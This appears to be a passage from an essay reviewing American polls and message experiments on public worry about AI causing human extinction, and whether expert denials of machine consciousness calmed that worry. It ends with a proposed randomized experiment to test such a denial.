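Several polls have asked Americans directly about AI and human survival. Monmouth University asked in 2015 and again in 2023 (Monmouth University, 2023). YouGov asked 20,810 adults its own version of the question in 2023. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's post.

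| Poll | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, 2015 | How worried people are that machines with AI could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| Monmouth University, 2023 | The same | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned people are about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
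| Jain, mid-2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people are that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Only the two Monmouth polls are directly comparable. YouGov's blunter wording produced a figure nine points lower than Monmouth's in the same year. Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to because it includes both "could" and "potentially", and the poll followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents. The gap between 73% and 27% in the summer and autumn of 2026 mostly reflects the difference between worrying that something might happen and expecting that it will. A later YouGov survey found 41% concerned about the end of the human race, but it does not show a decline because the question was about "a technology", not AI.

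Still, the share of people who are not at all worried has shrunk, from 27% in 2015 to 16% in Monmouth's 2023 poll and 11% in Quinnipiac's. As late as November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks, so much of the latest rise in concern may have come after that.

More general worries about AI have also grown. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. Birnbaum's (2026) *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. But someone can give either answer while thinking only about jobs and schools.

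The published results of the Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026 include no question about extinction. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts that majority at 64% and reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This suggests that the public doesn't take control for granted, although people can also call something very important when they already expect it to happen. One respondent, a truck driver named Ron Theusch, brought up *Terminator* without mentioning the machines becoming conscious, and remembered it as the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

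These trends would be hard to explain if the dismissal had permanently persuaded a large part of the public. Searle's review came out in 2014, and experts rejected Lemoine's claim in 2022. By autumn 2026, only a quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned. Either the earlier reassurance wore off for many people or it never reached them.

The trends don't rule out an earlier effect. Pollsters interview different people each time, so their polls would not identify a reader whom Searle reassured in 2014 and ChatGPT alarmed in 2023. The rise might also have been steeper without the dismissal, and polls can't show whether it would have been.

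People can also accept the dismissal and still worry about survival. Someone who agrees with Searle but fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could truthfully tell Quinnipiac University pollsters that they were very concerned. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The dismissal evidently hasn't reassured the 33%. Some of the 52% may think an AI would never harm anyone on its own, while others may simply consider people the greater danger.

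### What experiments with messages can show

Researchers have run several experiments on how people react to warnings about AI. Unlike the polls, experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else that happened in those years.

The largest research project was by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three studies from 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

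The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The result was much weaker on a ten-point scale. People still cared about present harms, which they rated as more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read.

So a warning can register within a few minutes, even with people who mostly doubt that AI is conscious. That makes it less plausible that the public discounts every warning as a story about machine minds. But none of the headlines contained the dismissal. Hoes and Gilardi tested a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing.

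*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject of machine minds. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests what to buy or watch). Half of the readers got a version that described the systems in human terms. In one such article, they read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people rated statements about losing control of AI, such as the claim that humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced system.

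The wording made little or no difference to the 718 people in these groups. For both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on views about loss of control, although the result for language models alone was inconclusive. If describing machines as thinking and deciding doesn't make people more afraid of losing control, avoiding such descriptions probably won't reassure them. However, an expert's flat statement that a machine has no mind is a much stronger message than a change of verbs.

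Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. They also described a conversation with a chatbot in more human terms, as one would expect if people take warnings as claims about machine minds. But Hou and colleagues did not change the articles' wording, and readers may have picked up the vocabulary from them.

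Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, asked which warnings would make people act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, asking each of them 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last.

This result is weak evidence of whether people believe the warnings, since the method forces a choice and a message can come last even if everyone accepts it. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Counting these voters as reassured would be a mistake, because they seem to have accepted the forecast while worrying more about everyday concerns such as rent.

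*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event at Harvard in March 2026, where the audience's average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from about 51% to 57%. It rose even though the moderator put counterarguments to the speaker, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. That example concerned the models' abilities rather than consciousness.

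### What speakers disagree about

If the dismissal were a major source of public calm, it should appear in the arguments the public hears. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, a popular series of long conversations with scientists and technology executives. They extracted each speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and classified the premises as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

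The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. The main example compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun's quoted premises are that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people will have AI assistants to protect them from manipulative AI. None of these concerns consciousness. Definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as real human connection.

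Searle's argument depends heavily on what counts as a real motive or real intelligence, so it would have shown up as a dispute about definitions. Such disputes weren't the main ones, which suggests that his kind of argument was not central on this podcast. The evidence is weaker against other versions of the dismissal. For example, "A machine without feelings would never turn on us" is a claim about cause and effect, and the five types of premise don't separate it from claims about off switches. About three-quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one unstated premise. Koçak and colleagues studied what guests said, which may not be what listeners found convincing.

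### Other reasons to be calm

Most of the people who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 gave reasons that had nothing to do with minds. Among the most common was that AI was not a threat yet, which about 74 people said. One noted that 39 years had passed since they wrote a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and another said they couldn't get Siri to transcribe a text message.

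The belief that powerful AI was decades away also fits the polls better than the dismissal does. When chatbots began writing working programs, people who had been calm because of that belief had a reason to think again, while those who had been calm because they thought machines feel nothing did not. The second group would have had a reason if they had come to believe that machines do feel, but surveys up to 2024 show little sign of that. If the dismissal had been the main source of calm, then, concern should have risen less than it did. This isn't conclusive, since people may have learned in the meantime that the warnings don't depend on consciousness.

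Trust in human control, which about 30 people in the 2023 study relied on, is harder to tell apart from the dismissal. Several of them said that a computer can only do what somebody programmed it to do. For some people, this may be another way of saying "it has no mind". The attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to reconsider, but not to think that machines are conscious.

Wishful thinking is another possible explanation. Nobody wants to believe that everyone will die, and a person who badly wants a reason not to believe it may accept the first one on offer. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on research into reminders of death, say more specifically that people become defensive and play down or reject the message. The researchers also say that people underestimate growth that keeps doubling, so a sudden leap in AI seems unrealistic, and that people find it hard to engage with a danger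 unlike anything in their own lives. The message test doesn't show which of these is at work, because it measured only which messages people preferred.

Defensiveness can't be the usual reaction to warnings about AI, because both the catastrophe headlines in the Zurich studies and the evening at Harvard raised people's estimates of the danger. It may still affect a minority, and would then partly explain why they accepted the dismissal. A reader who wants comfort will accept a philosopher's claim that machines can't want anything, but would just as readily have accepted an engineer's claim that there is always an off switch.

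### An experiment on the denial itself

No published experiment seems to have shown people a warning about AI, then an expert's denial that AI is conscious, and measured how worried they were. No one seems to have tested a correction of such a denial either. The nearest substitute is the work by Pauketat and colleagues on an imaginary assistant called Corion, but its results varied from one experiment to the next. The researchers also asked about support for banning advanced forms of AI. People who read that Corion had feelings supported bans more in the second experiment and less in the third, and the fourth found no difference.

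A direct test would not be difficult. Every participant would read the same short warning about loss of control. The researchers would then assign people at random to three groups of 600:

1. The first group reads the warning, then a statement by a well-known physicist about how universities teach programming.
2. The second group reads the warning, then a statement of the same length in which the same physicist says that AI is not conscious and understands nothing.
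3. The third group reads what the second group reads, plus one sentence pointing out that the warning does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Giving the first group something irrelevant from the same physicist keeps the length and the famous name constant. Everyone would then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely such a loss of control is. A separate question would cover harm from people who misuse AI, because polls can mix the two worries. Asking again two weeks later would show whether any reassurance lasted.

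In the second Corion experiment, the difference between feeling and not feeling shifted ratings of harm by about a third of a standard deviation. A single denial would probably shift them less. With 600 people in each group, the researchers would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation.

| Why the denial might or might not calm people | Effect of the denial | Effect of adding the correction |
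|---|---|---|
| They take the warning to be about machine minds, or answer that easier question instead | Concern falls | Concern returns |
| They believe that only a conscious machine could be dangerous | Concern falls | Little change |
| They want comfort and will accept any reassurance | Concern falls | Little change |
| They were relying on distance in time or trust in control | No change | No change |

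The second and third explanations predict the same results, so the experiment needs a fourth group. This group would read the warning and then a different reassurance from the physicist, for example that engineers can always switch a system off. If that reassurance worked just as well on the same people, denying consciousness would have no special effect. It would also help to ask participants a week earlier whether they think an unconscious machine could be dangerous, because the second explanation predicts that the denial will work mainly on those who say no.

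A fifth group would read the warning and the correction without the denial. The correction repeats that there is something to worry about, so it could raise concern by acting as a second warning. If it raised concern just as much in people who had never seen the denial, the researchers could not conclude that it had undone the denial's effect.

The denial might also raise concern in the second group, because some participants may find a powerful machine without feelings more frightening than one that might pity them.

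To turn the result into a number of people, researchers would also have to find out how many had come across such a denial in ordinary life. If one adult in ten had, and it had reassured one in ten of those, the dismissal would have reassured 1% of adults. That is more than two million people in the United States, but a poll of a thousand would be too small to detect the difference.
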